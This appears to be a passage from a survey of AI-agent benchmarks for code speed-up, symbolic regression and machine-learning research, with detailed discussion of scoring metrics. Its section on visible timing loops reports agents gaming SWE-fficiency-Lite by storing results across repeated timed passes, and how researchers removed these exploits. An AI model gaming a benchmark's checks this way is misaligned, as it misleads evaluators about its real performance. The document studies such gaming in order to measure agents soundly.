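The order below the top two is uncertain. Timing the same finished programs again changes an agent's score by about 1.5 percentage points. Rerunning the agent from scratch changes it more, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. Liu and colleagues also resampled the 32 tasks to test how much the ranking depends on the choice of tasks, and found no clear difference between any two neighbours among the lower fourteen agents. The table is good evidence that the Claude models beat Hy3, but not that GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differ.

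### When the agent can see the timed workload

Accelerate Bench keeps some of its inputs private so that programs must be fast on data the agent has not seen. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two benchmarks that differ on this point. Both give the agent a repository of real code and a script to make faster, then compare the result with a human expert's patch. GSO, with 102 tasks, times the new code on hidden workloads. SWE-fficiency-Lite, with 100 tasks, times only the script the agent already has.

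PerfAgent gives a coding agent up to five attempts at a task. Before each attempt, it gives the agent a summary of where the program spends its time. After each attempt, it reruns the relevant tests and measures the speed. It returns the version that ran fastest on the visible script. OpenHands is an ordinary coding harness. The table gives the share of tasks on which GPT-5.1 reached at least 95% of the expert's speed-up, after Deng and colleagues removed scoring exploits.

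| System | GSO (hidden workloads) | SWE-fficiency-Lite (visible script) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 19.6% | 26% |
| PerfAgent | 39.2% | 74% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the lower scores on GSO to its hidden workloads, but GSO is also harder in other ways. Its median expert patch changes 140 lines, compared with 20 in SWE-fficiency-Lite, and 59% of its patches involve lower-level languages such as C, compared with 12%.

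Their results by language allow a rough correction. If GSO had the same mix of languages as SWE-fficiency-Lite, OpenHands would score about 29% on it and PerfAgent about 48%. OpenHands would then do about equally well on both benchmarks, while PerfAgent would lead it by 19 points on GSO, where the workload is hidden, and by 48 points on SWE-fficiency-Lite, where it is visible. Repeated tuning on a visible script could explain this difference if some of the gains don't carry over to other inputs. The remaining difference in difficulty between the benchmarks could also contribute. Timing the same patches on both the visible script and unseen inputs would show whether the gains carry over.

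An agent that can see the timing loop can also cheat. SWE-fficiency-Lite runs its script many times within one process, so a program can store the answer on the first pass and return it on the rest. Deng and colleagues gave one agent only the measured time as feedback, and it matched the expert on 62% of tasks. After they removed 18 exploits, 14 of which stored results in this way, the figure was 44%. When they reran the agent with a feedback script that timed only the first pass, the number of exploits fell to 3. Timing a single pass adds some variation to the measured time, but this averaged less than 3% of the running time.

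This remedy conflicts with the usual advice to warm a program up and average several timings. An experimenter can do both by using a new input for every timing, which makes stored answers useless.

### Where a speed-up comes from

A program can become faster because it uses compiled code or a better library, spreads the work over several cores, or follows a better algorithm. The score doesn't distinguish between these. Compiled code tends to give a roughly constant factor, and parallelism can rarely give more than the number of cores, but the gain from a better algorithm can grow with the input. For example, replacing a method that needs n² steps with one that needs n log₂ n cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 when n is 1,000, and about 50,000 when n is a million. Timing the winning program again on one core and on several input sizes therefore helps show where the speed-up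 came from.

On AlgoTune, the easy gains seem to come from compiled code and libraries. In the log that Santilli examined, the agent worked in Python and got most of its speed-up from compilation tools such as Cython and from faster external libraries. *RL4RLA* (2026) made five new AlgoTune tasks to test whether AlgoTuner would discover randomised methods for linear algebra, which save work by sampling a large matrix. With GPT-4o and 20 iterations per task, AlgoTuner found only conventional methods without random sampling. This is weak evidence about current agents, because GPT-4o is an old model and the inputs were small enough to solve in about 10 milliseconds. Randomised methods are mainly faster on large matrices, so a conventional method may have been the right choice here.

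Liu and colleagues measured how much an agent could gain without changing the source code. They applied a fixed set of standard compiler options, vector instructions (which process several numbers at once) and thread settings to each application. This reduced running time by an average of only 3.85%, and the speed-up exceeded 1.25 on just one task, the molecular simulator GROMACS, where it was 2.23. GPT-6 Astra's three runs on GROMACS achieved speed-ups between 2.18 and 2.21, slightly below that of the fixed settings, so they do not show strong optimisation.

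Other large gains in the same benchmark required more than changing settings. On a task that involves solving a large system of equations, the standard settings gave no speed-up, while GPT-6 Astra's programs ran 29 to 37 times as fast as the original. The equations have a regular structure that allows a direct solution. Liu and colleagues wrote a direct solver that was 21 to 22 times as fast as the original, and a program by DeepSeek-V4-Flash was about 26 times as fast. These are algorithmic improvements, but they depend on the structure of this system and would not speed up an equation solver in general.

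For an earlier version of the benchmark, a language model labelled the techniques in 476 final programs by five agents. Of these programs, 225 changed the computation itself, including by reusing earlier results, 132 used parallel or vector code, and 40 changed compiler and build settings. Of the programs with parallel or vector code, 63% were correct and at least 1.25 times as fast, compared with 48% of those that changed the computation. Many programs used several techniques, so these percentages do not show how much each technique contributed.

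Some speed-ups cannot be divided among their causes. In one quantum-circuit simulator, an agent delayed loading some large libraries and also sent more circuits to a fast simulator that did not need those libraries. The delay alone made the original program only 1.01 times as fast, because it still had to load the libraries later. With the other change in place, the same delay made the program about 6.4 times as fast. Testing each change alone would have made the delay look useless.

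A timing score also can't show whether a program contains a new idea. For *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed the main contribution from published computer-science code and asked agents to write a replacement that beats the original on hidden workloads. In one task, a client looks up a database entry without revealing which one. The program by the model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced a long list of values in each reply with two checksums, a technique from disk storage, and cut the data sent per lookup by far more than any other passing program. GPT-6.1 Sol's program saved much less data but scored slightly higher. Mang and colleagues noticed Muse Wonder's idea only when they read the code.

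## Symbolic regression tasks

To see what symbolic regression involves, suppose that y takes these values:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 3 | 9 | 19 |

In ordinary regression, the user chooses the form of the formula, such as a straight line, and the computer finds only the constants. In symbolic regression, the computer has to find the form as well, and many forms can fit the same data. For example, y = 2x² + 1 and y = 2x² + 1 + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) both pass through the points (0, 1), (1, 3), (2, 9) and (3, 19), but at x = 4 the first gives 33 and the second gives 57.

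Most agents divide the work between a language model and a numerical optimiser. The model proposes a form with unknown constants, such as c₀ + c₁x². The optimiser finds the constants that fit best, and the evaluator returns the remaining error. Four systems recur in comparisons:

- PySR uses no language model. It improves a population of formulas by random changes and recombination.
- LaSR adds a language model to PySR. The model describes in words what the good formulas have in common, and these descriptions guide later proposals.
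- LLM-SR has the model write each formula as a short Python function, and it keeps the results on ten islands, much as FunSearch does.
- SR-Scientist, which Xia, Sun and Liu (2025), in *SR-Scientist*, introduced, gives the model tools for analysing the data and testing formulas, and lets it choose its own steps.

### From textbook equations to LLM-SRBench

SRBench, a standard benchmark from 2021, includes the Feynman set, 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. These were a fair test for programs that received only numbers. A language model also receives the variable names and a description of the problem, and the equation was probably in its training data. If the variables are force, mass and acceleration, it can write F = ma without using the numbers.

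In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found signs of such recall when they asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for formulas. On the Feynman problems, the error fell sharply within the first few attempts, though this could also mean the problems were easy. Systems also did much better on Feynman equations than on unfamiliar rearrangements of similar complexity, which is harder to explain without recall.

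Those rearrangements form LSR-Transform, the first of the two sets in LLM-SRBench. Shojaee and colleagues built it by solving each Feynman equation for one of its inputs instead of its usual output. For example, the formula for an oscillator's energy, E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x², becomes a formula for its mass, m = 4E / ((ω² + ω₀²)x²). This produced 471 candidates. Algebra software could not solve 53 of them, and a complexity limit removed another 307, leaving 111. The limit keeps the new formulas about as complex as the originals, so that any extra difficulty comes from their unfamiliar form.

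A model that remembers the original equation can still rearrange it. Xia and colleagues left LSR-Transform out of their tests for this reason, after finding that the error on nearly half of its problems was already small in the first iteration. But one iteration of SR-Scientist allows up to 25 turns of data analysis and testing, so a small error that early is only weak evidence that the model remembered the equation.

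The second set, LSR-Synth, combines familiar scientific terms with invented ones. One chemistry problem gives the rate of a reaction as

−kA² + k_z A² / (βA⁴ + 1),

where A is a concentration and the other letters are constants. The first term is standard in chemistry, and the second is an addition suggested by GPT-4o. Shojaee and colleagues kept only formulas that a numerical solver could handle and that GPT-4o judged to be new, and two subject experts then checked that they were plausible. The paper has 128 such problems: 36 in chemistry, 24 in biology, 43 in physics and 25 in materials science. Later snapshots have 129, with one more in physics.

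The benchmark allows each system 1,000 model calls per problem. According to *Deliberate Evolution* (Pang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), LaSR also tries about 100,000 changes without calling the model, so systems that make the same number of calls do not necessarily use the same amount of computation.

### Measuring the fit

LLM-SRBench measures fit in two ways. If yᵢ is the true value at test point i, ŷᵢ is the formula's prediction and ȳ is the mean of the true values, then accuracy within a tolerance τ is

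Acc_τ = 1 if |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| / |yᵢ| ≤ τ at every test point, and 0 otherwise,

and the normalized mean squared error is

NMSE = Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

Papers report the share of problems on which a system achieves Acc_τ = 1. An NMSE of 0 is perfect, and always predicting the mean gives an NMSE of 1.

These measures can conflict. Suppose the true values at two points are 0.1 and 10, and a formula predicts 0.12 and 10. The NMSE is only about 0.000008, but the first prediction is off by 20%, so the formula fails at a tolerance of 10%. One point near zero can therefore determine the result. To limit this effect, Xia and colleagues and Pang and colleagues discard the worst 5% of predictions before applying the tolerance. They also use a tolerance of 1%, which is stricter than the original paper's 10%.

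An in-domain test uses new points from within the training data's range, while an out-of-domain test uses points beyond it. Each LSR-Synth problem has 4,000 training points and 500 test points of each kind. For time-dependent processes, the out-of-domain points come from the last tenth of the period. LSR-Transform has no out-of-domain test.

### Good fits with the wrong formula

Search programs often replace a function with a polynomial that approximates it only over a limited range. For example, x − x³/6 stays within 0.06% of sin x between −0.5 and 0.5, but at x = 3 it gives −1.5, while sin 3 is about 0.14. In one physics problem that Pang and colleagues describe, the true form, without constants, is sin(t) + sin(v) + v. LLM-SR returned sin(t) + v + v² + v³, with powers of v in place of sin(v).

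Cham, Tama and Wang (2026), in *Know When the Equation Is Wrong*, measured how common the problem is on 109 LSR-Synth problems. One version of their system, which shows the model where earlier formulas fit badly, reached a median in-domain NMSE of 0.00000002 with 125 model calls per problem, but its top formula recovered the correct function on only 12 of the 104 problems where they could check. On a population-growth problem, the leading formulas were almost identical over the training data, with an NMSE between them of about 0.000003, but differed just beyond that range, where the NMSE rose to 0.33.

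Out-of-domain tests expose many wrong formulas, but a wrong formula can still fit the extra range by chance. Symbolic accuracy compares the form of the answer with that of the true formula. Exact text matching would be too strict, since x + x² and x(1 + x) are the same function. Shojaee and colleagues therefore replace the constants with placeholders and ask GPT-4o whether the two forms are equivalent. GPT-4o agreed with human judgement on 123 of 130 sampled problems (94.6%).

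This agreement rate can overstate how well the judge recognizes correct formulas, because they are rare. If 10% of the sampled answers were correct, a judge that always answered "no" would agree with people 90% of the time. Separate agreement rates for correct and incorrect answers would be more informative. However, across systems and models, higher symbolic accuracy went with better out-of-domain predictions, which gives the judge some independent support.

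### Results since 2025

The first results used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B, all of which are now old. The table gives the best score from any system using a language model, next to PySR's.

| Problems | Symbolic accuracy: best with a model | Symbolic accuracy: PySR | Within 10%: best with a model | Within 10%: PySR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSR-Transform | 31.5% | 8.1% | 50.5% | 56.8% |
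| Chemistry | 11.1% | 0% | 66.7% | 41.7% |
| Biology | 25.3% | 0% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Physics | 9.9% | 4.5% | 36.4% | 29.6% |
| Materials science | 28.1% | 0% | 88.3% | 68.0% |

On LSR-Transform, PySR fitted the most problems but found the right form far less often than LLM-SR, which scored 31.5% on that measure. Each of the four LSR-Synth subjects has few problems, so a single problem changes a subject's score by two to four percentage points.

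Later systems report much better fits, under different settings:

| System | Model | Problems | Limit per problem | Tolerance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR-Scientist | GPT-OSS-120B | LSR-Synth (129) | 1,000 turns | 1%, worst 5% of points dropped | 63.6% |
| Deliberate Evolution | Qwen3-4B | LSR-Transform (111) | 400 candidates | 1%, worst 5% of points dropped | 50.5% |
| PTB-Search | Llama-3.1-8B | Both sets (239) | 100 calls | 10% | 73.2% |
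| PTB-Search | DeepSeek-V4 | Both sets (239) | 100 calls | 10% | 77.0% |

These scores cannot be used to rank the three systems, because the problems, tolerances and models all differ. Comparisons within each paper are more useful, but they also depend on the model. SR-Scientist beat LLM-SR by 35 percentage points with GPT-OSS-120B but by only 8 with Qwen3-Coder-480B. LLM-SR did best with the Qwen model, and SR-Scientist did best with GPT-OSS-120B. Deliberate Evolution, which gives the model an analysis of each formula's errors, beat the next-best system on LSR-Transform by about 20 points with Qwen3-4B but by less than 2 with Llama-3.1-8B.

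*Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (Li, 2026) presents PTB-Search, which asks the model for 100 independent formulas, breaks them into terms and adds some generic terms. A conventional program then looks for up to six terms that together fit the data well. PTB-Search scored 73.2%, compared with 49.2% for LLM-SR, which used the same model and ten times as many calls. Li took the LLM-SR figure from the original benchmark results and did not rerun the system.

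Li also compared evolutionary search with independent sampling in a matched test, giving each method 75 runs of 100 calls. A run counted as solved if its formula had an out-of-domain NMSE below one millionth. Each method solved 16 runs. When the prompt told the model to combine the best parts of several earlier formulas, the number fell to 11. PTB-Search solved 50, but Li had used these same problems to design it.

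PTB-Search solved 23 of 90 runs that played no part in its design. It solved 24 with the generic terms alone and 15 with the model's terms alone. Adding the model's terms to the generic ones halved the median error but did not increase the number solved. Much of the system's success therefore seems to come from the conventional search.

### What a fixed vocabulary can reach

Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, examined this possibility directly. They built a fixed vocabulary from mathematical operators that an earlier paper had used with PySR. For each variable v, it contains ten terms:

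v, v², v³, sin(av), cos(av), exp(av), exp(−av), log(|v| + a), √|v| and |v|ᵃ,

where a is a constant to be fitted. Products of terms bring the total to 30 for two variables and 60 for three. The program that uses this vocabulary never sees the variables' names or the description of the problem.

The search starts with a formula that contains each variable as a simple term. In each round, it tries adding each remaining term separately, refits all the constants and keeps the term that reduces the training error most. It stops after five rounds, or sooner if the best new term reduces the error by less than 0.1% or the fit is almost perfect.

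Yao and colleagues ran the same search with terms from a language model. Given the problem's description and a summary of the data, the model proposed 14 terms, and the program added up to 20 products of them. In a "blinded" version, the model saw anonymous variables and no description. Other versions combined the model's terms with the fixed vocabulary, or with a deliberately weak one of only powers and products. The table gives averages over four runs on each of the 129 problems. The "strict" column requires an NMSE below 10⁻⁸ on both the in-domain and out-of-domain tests.

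| Terms available to the search | Within 1% | Strict | Symbolic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vocabulary | 77.7% | 39.5% | 19.8% |
| Model's terms | 49.8% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| Model's terms, blinded | 41.1% | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| Fixed vocabulary + model's terms | 77.3% | 39.3% | 18.8% |
| Fixed vocabulary + model's terms, blinded | 77.7% | 40.9% | 20.2% |
| Weak vocabulary | 27.5% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
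| Weak vocabulary + model's terms | 58.1% | 16.7% | 10.1% |
| Weak vocabulary + model's terms, blinded | 49.8% | 11.8% | 5.0% |

SR-Scientist's best published scores are 63.6% within 1% and 7.8% for symbolic accuracy. A program with no scientific knowledge of the problem scored higher on both measures, so a high score on LSR-Synth does not by itself show that a system used such knowledge. The complete formulas are new, so a system cannot recite them, but they are built largely from familiar mathematical pieces that a conventional search can also find.

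The model's knowledge did help, since its terms did about nine percentage points better at the 1% tolerance when it could read the description. But the fixed vocabulary also solved 254 of the 257 runs that the model's terms solved. The model's terms raised the final score only when the vocabulary had gaps, as the weak one did. Even then, the blinded terms provided about three quarters of the gain, so most of it came from a wider choice of mathematical terms and did not depend on the description.

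The fixed vocabulary often gave a close fit without the right formula. Of the 36 chemistry formulas that Shojaee and colleagues list, 24 contain a term that the vocabulary cannot express exactly, such as cos(log(A + 1)). It still fitted about 33 of the 36 within 1%, so it must have substituted other terms in many of those 24. This helps explain why its symbolic accuracy is so much lower than its accuracy within 1%.

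The study may also understate what the model contributed. In 26 of the 516 runs, only the model's terms led to a symbolically correct formula. The combined search missed all 26 because adding more terms changed which term it picked in the early rounds. Always choosing the better of the two separate answers would have raised symbolic accuracy from 19.8% to 24.8%. The model also proposed its terms only once per run, so the experiment did not test what an agent like SR-Scientist adds by examining the remaining errors and revising its ideas.

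Yao and colleagues limit their conclusion to this version of LSR-Synth and to the vocabularies and budgets they tried. They do not claim that language models are unnecessary for symbolic regression. They also do not claim that their program is better than SR-Scientist in general, since they took SR-Scientist's scores from the earlier paper and the two systems had different budgets and ways of writing formulas. The score also depends on the vocabulary. A second one, without cosines or free powers, scored 70.0% within 1%.

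One of their tests used only 15 problems, too few to support firm conclusions. They removed either the operators that the true formula needed or the same number of irrelevant ones. At the 1% tolerance, removing the needed operators lowered the score by 10 percentage points more than removing irrelevant ones (95% confidence interval 0 to 21.7). The difference was clearer on the strict measure, at 20 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 36.7).

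Yao and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers run a fixed-vocabulary search before release and label the problems it solves. Experimenters can do the same with an existing benchmark. If an agent's advantage disappears when a conventional search is given the same data and a reasonable set of terms, the benchmark provides little evidence that the model's scientific knowledge was needed.

### Comparing symbolic accuracies across papers

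Symbolic accuracy depends heavily on the judge, even though it looks like the most meaningful score. Shojaee and colleagues' results for LLM-SR with Llama-3.1-8B average about 10% over LSR-Synth. The best LLM-SR figure that Yao and colleagues quote from the SR-Scientist paper is only 5.4%, although that paper used newer and mostly larger models. SR-Scientist's own score is 7.8%. Copying these numbers into one table would put the older LLM-SR, running on a small model, ahead of SR-Scientist, which fits the data far better when both use the same model.

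When a language model judges the same formula several times, the rule for handling disagreement among its answers can nearly triple the score. Yao and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B to judge each formula ten times and accepted a formula only if all ten answers were "yes". Of 4,128 formulas, 445 (10.8%) passed. Another 813 received mixed votes, and counting those as correct would raise the share to 30.5%.

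The rules for deciding whether two formulas are the same also differ. Yao and colleagues let the judge set the constants on extra terms to zero. Under this rule, 2x² + 1 + cx³ is a correct answer when the true formula is 2x² + 1, even if the fitted value of c is not zero. This favors longer formulas, which have more chances to contain the right one. Cham and colleagues compare the forms of the formulas with algebra software, which makes the check repeatable. Because the software can miss equivalent formulas written in different ways, they also test whether the two functions give the same values after refitting the constants.

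Comparing systems on symbolic accuracy therefore requires judging all their formulas again with one judge and one set of rules. Numerical accuracy also has to be rescored under one set of rules, because the fixed vocabulary's score falls from 77.7% to 62.6% when the tolerance tightens from 1% to 0.1%.

*SurfaceBench* (Kabra, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) relies less on a judge because it also compares shapes. It has 183 three-dimensional surfaces, whose equations come in three forms. An explicit equation gives the height z from x and y, an implicit one states a condition on all three coordinates, and a parametric one computes all three from two other variables. A sphere can be written in any of these forms, so comparing the equations alone can be misleading.

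The evaluator samples points on the true and proposed surfaces and aligns the two shapes. It then calculates the Chamfer distance by averaging the squared distance from each point to the nearest point on the other surface, and adding the averages for the two directions. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between the surfaces, so it reveals a missing piece that an average might hide. However, alignment removes differences in position, rotation and size, so a sphere with the wrong radius could still receive a perfect distance score.

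Here too, a system can do better on symbolic form but fit the data less closely. On explicit surfaces, OpenEvolve with GPT-4o-mini had a symbolic accuracy of 50%, compared with 25% for PySR, but a worse fit, with a Chamfer distance of 2.69 compared with 0.13. Kabra and colleagues attribute such results to poorly fitted constants in formulas of the right general form. Across the whole benchmark, systems with a language model recovered the exact equation, apart from trivial simplifications, in 4% of cases, and traditional systems in 6%.

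## Machine-learning research tasks

In a machine-learning research task, the agent changes how a model trains, and each score requires a training run that can take from a few minutes to more than a day. The agent therefore gets far fewer attempts than in circle packing, and deciding what to try becomes a large part of the work. The tasks differ mostly in how much of the research the agent must do. They range from simple tasks, where people supply the code, the data and the measure of success, to open ones, where people supply little more than a question.

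### One number from a short training run

A simple example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a single training script that runs for five minutes. The agent may change anything in the script, including the model's design. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the measure for autoresearch as validation loss in bits per byte. Training a small model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, is a similar task.

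Validation loss measures how well a language model predicts text that it did not train on. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If it gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came i-th, and the text has B bytes, then

bits per byte = (1/B) Σ −log₂ pᵢ,

and lower is better. An ordinary English letter takes one byte. If the model gives the word "bread" a probability of 1/8, the loss is 3 bits over five bytes, or 0.6 bits per byte.

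The division by bytes is there because an agent may change how the script cuts text into tokens. Training software usually reports the loss per token, in natural logarithms, and that figure can mislead, as two invented models show:

| Model | Loss per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 4.5 | 0.96 |
| B | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.06 |

Model A predicts the text better. Model B has the lower loss per token only because its tokens are shorter and easier to guess.

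The five-minute limit makes this partly a speed-up task, since faster code can process more text before time runs out. The same script can therefore score differently on a different GPU. An agent can also reach a low loss without a new idea. Chi and colleagues cite a comparison in which the agent's edits resembled a search over numerical settings and did worse than CMA-ES and TPE, two conventional methods for choosing such settings.

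### AIRS-Bench and its logarithmic score

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 tasks from 17 papers, on subjects such as question answering, forecasting and predicting the properties of molecules. For each task, the agent receives training data, test inputs without their answers, and the scoring script, but no starting code. It has 24 hours on one GPU to train a model and submit its predictions.

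The tasks use different measures, so the benchmark converts each result s to a normalized score:

NS = (φ(s) − φ(s_min)) / (φ(s_ref) − φ(s_min)), where φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − s_opt|.

Here s_min is the worst score of any tested agent, s_ref is the best published result, and s_opt is the best possible value. A normalized score of 1 means the agent matches the best published result. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold reduction in the gap to s_opt adds the same amount to the normalized score, so going from 0.9 to 0.99 accuracy counts as much as going from 0.99 to 0.999.

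One task consists of short mathematical word problems, for which the best published accuracy is 0.942. Suppose the worst agent scored 0.10 and another scored 0.80. The values of φ are 0.046 for the worst agent, 0.699 for the other agent and 1.237 for the published result, so

NS = (0.699 − 0.046) / (1.237 − 0.046) = 0.55.

Without the logarithm, the score would be 0.83. The score with the logarithm is lower because the agent still makes more than three times as many errors as the published method.

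A normalized score also depends on which other agents were evaluated. If the worst agent had scored 0.60 instead of 0.10, the same accuracy of 0.80 would give a normalized score of only 0.36. Anyone adding a system to a published table should therefore use the table's original values of s_min.

Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 agents at least ten times on each task, and the best agent's average score was 0.40. Failed runs count as 0, so the last column below divides each agent's average by its share of valid runs to give a rough estimate of its score on those runs. "Search" means the harness repeatedly modified the best program so far.

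| Model | Method | Valid runs | Average score | Score per valid run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | One attempt | 17.0% | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Search | 84.0% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| gpt-oss-120b | One attempt | 32.5% | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Search | 80.0% | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Search raised the averages by a factor of 2.5 to 5, but the score per valid run hardly changed. Most of the benefit seems to have come from producing a working program more often. This comparison may understate how much search improves scores on valid runs, because the single attempts that worked could have been mostly on easier tasks.

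These models are now old. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of search with the newer Qwen3.6-27B and a revised validation procedure, and the search averaged 0.684. They then had the model write 15 candidate programs at each step and choose one to run. This raised the average to 0.711 when the model only read the candidates, and to 0.729 when it could first run small pilot experiments. Running all 15 and keeping the best on validation data, without counting the extra time, gave 0.748. Choosing with pilot experiments therefore achieved about 70% of the gain from running every candidate.

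An agent can match a published result here by combining known methods, and the score gives no extra credit for a new method. A shortfall is also hard to interpret. On the word problems, part of the gap may reflect the tools available, because the reference result comes from a paper on large language models, while the pretrained models that Lupidi and colleagues stored for the agents date from 2021 or earlier.

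### Improving a method that already works

In AI4AI-Bench, the agent is given ten working research codebases, each with its own training method, and tries to improve the method. It has four hours on one GPU and can check its ideas with a quick approximate measure. It then submits only its code. For the eight tasks that involve training, the evaluators use this code to train a model from scratch for up to 12 hours, then score the model with a final measure that the agent could not run. The original code goes through the same procedure, so a difference in score comes from the changes to the code or from chance.

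The benchmark gives a score of 0 to a model that has learned nothing useful, 0.1 to the original method and 1 to the best value the measure allows. One task is to remove weights from a language model, whose perplexity is then measured. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The original method leaves a perplexity of 53.4, and one agent reduced it to 16.2. On a logarithmic scale, this is 30% of the way from 53.4 to the ideal value of 1, so the score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37.

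Chi and colleagues tested 29 configurations, each a combination of model, harness and reasoning effort, once on every task. The mean score was 0.166, and the best configuration, Claude Opus 5 at medium effort, averaged 0.288. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1, meaning the agent made the method worse or returned nothing usable.

The average scores understate the agents' performance because the top score is often unattainable. For example, a perplexity of 1 would require predicting every token of a text with certainty. On another task, which involves averaging the weights of several image classifiers, the best agent raised accuracy from 68.6% to 70.1%, but its score rose only from 0.1 to 0.143.

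One task, in which the original code trains a model to solve board puzzles by trial and error, also has a large effect on the ranking. The agents that reached a perfect score instead generated many boards, labelled each step with the best move and trained the model to imitate those moves. This is sensible, but it works only where a program can calculate the best move. Without this task, Opus 5 at medium effort would fall from 0.288 to 0.209, behind the same model at maximum effort with 0.231.

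A language model sorted 263 submissions by the changes the agent made. In 141, the agent changed only how training was run, for example its length, its numerical settings or which saved version of the model to keep. In the other 122, it changed how the model learns, for example by changing the loss that training minimises. These 122 scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. The share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 64% at the highest. Stronger systems made these changes more often, so the difference in scores does not measure how much the changes themselves helped.

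MLS-Bench has 140 tasks in 12 areas and gives the agent less freedom. The agent may edit only one component of a system, and where it can change the model's size, a limit prevents it from winning with a bigger model. It can read the code of at least three strong human methods, and the benchmark tests each submission in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. The best human methods average 42.6 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five agents on the full benchmark, averaged 36.0 after up to three tests, so it would have scored higher on average by resubmitting the best method it had been shown. It beat the human methods in two areas, optimisation and robotics.

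FML-bench and ResearchGym are also suites of machine-learning research tasks. On ResearchGym, a GPT-5 agent improved on the baseline in one of 15 runs. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 30%, and GPT-5 is now an old model.

Lyu and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve on a few MLS-Bench tasks with only two of the three settings visible to it. Its scores on the visible settings held steady or rose, while its scores on the hidden setting fell. A benchmark that reported only the visible scores would have counted this as progress.

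### Twenty-four hours with a hidden test

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, from September 2026, tracks both kinds of score over a full day. Its 29 tasks include classifying images of birds against unfamiliar backgrounds and generating text faster on ordinary processors. All models use the same harness, Terminus 2, without internet access. An agent can submit any number of times, and after each submission it sees a validation score and the time remaining. Whenever a submission sets a new validation record, the evaluator also runs a hidden test on it and never shows the agent the result.

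Raw results again need a common scale. For measures with a best possible value, and with a reward of 0 for a trivial baseline, the conversion is

reward = u / (1 + u), where u = log(d₀/d) / log(d₀/d_ref).

Here d is the agent's distance from the best possible value, d₀ is the trivial baseline's distance and d_ref is a strong reference solution's distance. Matching the reference gives u = 1 and a reward of 0.5. If the baseline accuracy is 0.50 and the reference accuracy is 0.90, an agent with an accuracy of 0.95 has u = 1.43 and earns 0.59. Two other formulas handle measures with no upper limit.

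The headline score is the area under the autoresearch curve, or AUARC. It averages the hidden-test reward of the current best submission over the whole run:

AUARC = Σ rᵢ Δtᵢ / T,

where rᵢ is the reward held during interval i, Δtᵢ is the length of that interval and T is the total time. "Best" means best on validation, so the hidden-test reward can fall when a new submission replaces the old one. This happened in one of Claude Fable 5.1's runs on the text-generation task.

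An early gain adds more area under the reward curve than a late one of the same size, so which agent wins can depend on the test's length and the score used. Suppose agent A reaches a reward of 0.5 after one hour and stays there, while agent B reaches 0.3 after one hour and 0.7 after twelve. A has the higher final reward in a one-hour test, but B has the higher one in a twelve-hour test.

| Length of test | A: final reward | B: final reward | A: AUARC | B: AUARC |
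|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 18 hours | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 24 hours | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

B overtakes A on reward at hour 12 but on area only at hour 23. The two strongest models in AutoResearchExam followed a similar pattern. In curves fitted to the results, GPT-6 Astra led on hidden-test reward for about the first three hours, and Fable 5.1 led after that. Fable 5.1 took most of the day to overcome Astra's early lead in area (AUARC) and was narrowly ahead by hour 22. In a 12-hour test, Fable 5.1 would probably have won on final reward and Astra on AUARC.

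AUARC suits someone who may have to stop the run at any time, while the final reward suits someone who will wait a day and use only the last result. Neither metric includes the cost of model calls.

To see how well gains on the validation data carry over to the hidden test, Bespoke Labs compares the area under the validation curve, V, with the area under the hidden-test curve, T. The relative gap is (V − T) / max(|V|, |T|), so areas of 0.60 and 0.54 give a gap of 10%. A gap may mean that the agent overfitted its program to the validation data, or only that the hidden data is harder. A gap that widened during the run would be stronger evidence of overfitting.

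Agents also used their submissions differently. In a sample of 200 rounds per model, GPT-5.6 Sol changed only numerical settings in 55.5% of its rounds, compared with 7.0% for Fable 5.1. Part of this difference may arise because Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 sometimes ran private tests before submitting, and these tests do not count as rounds. Models that made more submissions did not tend to score higher.

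In a further experiment on 22 of the tasks, Bespoke Labs summarized the lessons of earlier runs in one sentence and added it to the prompt for a new 200-turn run.

| Average hidden-test reward | Claude Opus 5 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 turns, no hint | 0.441 | 0.403 |
| 200 turns with the hint | 0.547 | 0.447 |
| Full search, no hint | 0.592 | 0.449 |

The hint gave Opus 5 about 70% of the gain from the full search and Muse Spark nearly all of it. Much of what these agents found by searching can therefore be stated in one sentence. A similar sentence in one system's prompt could easily determine which system scores higher in a comparison.

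### Inventing a method and answering a question

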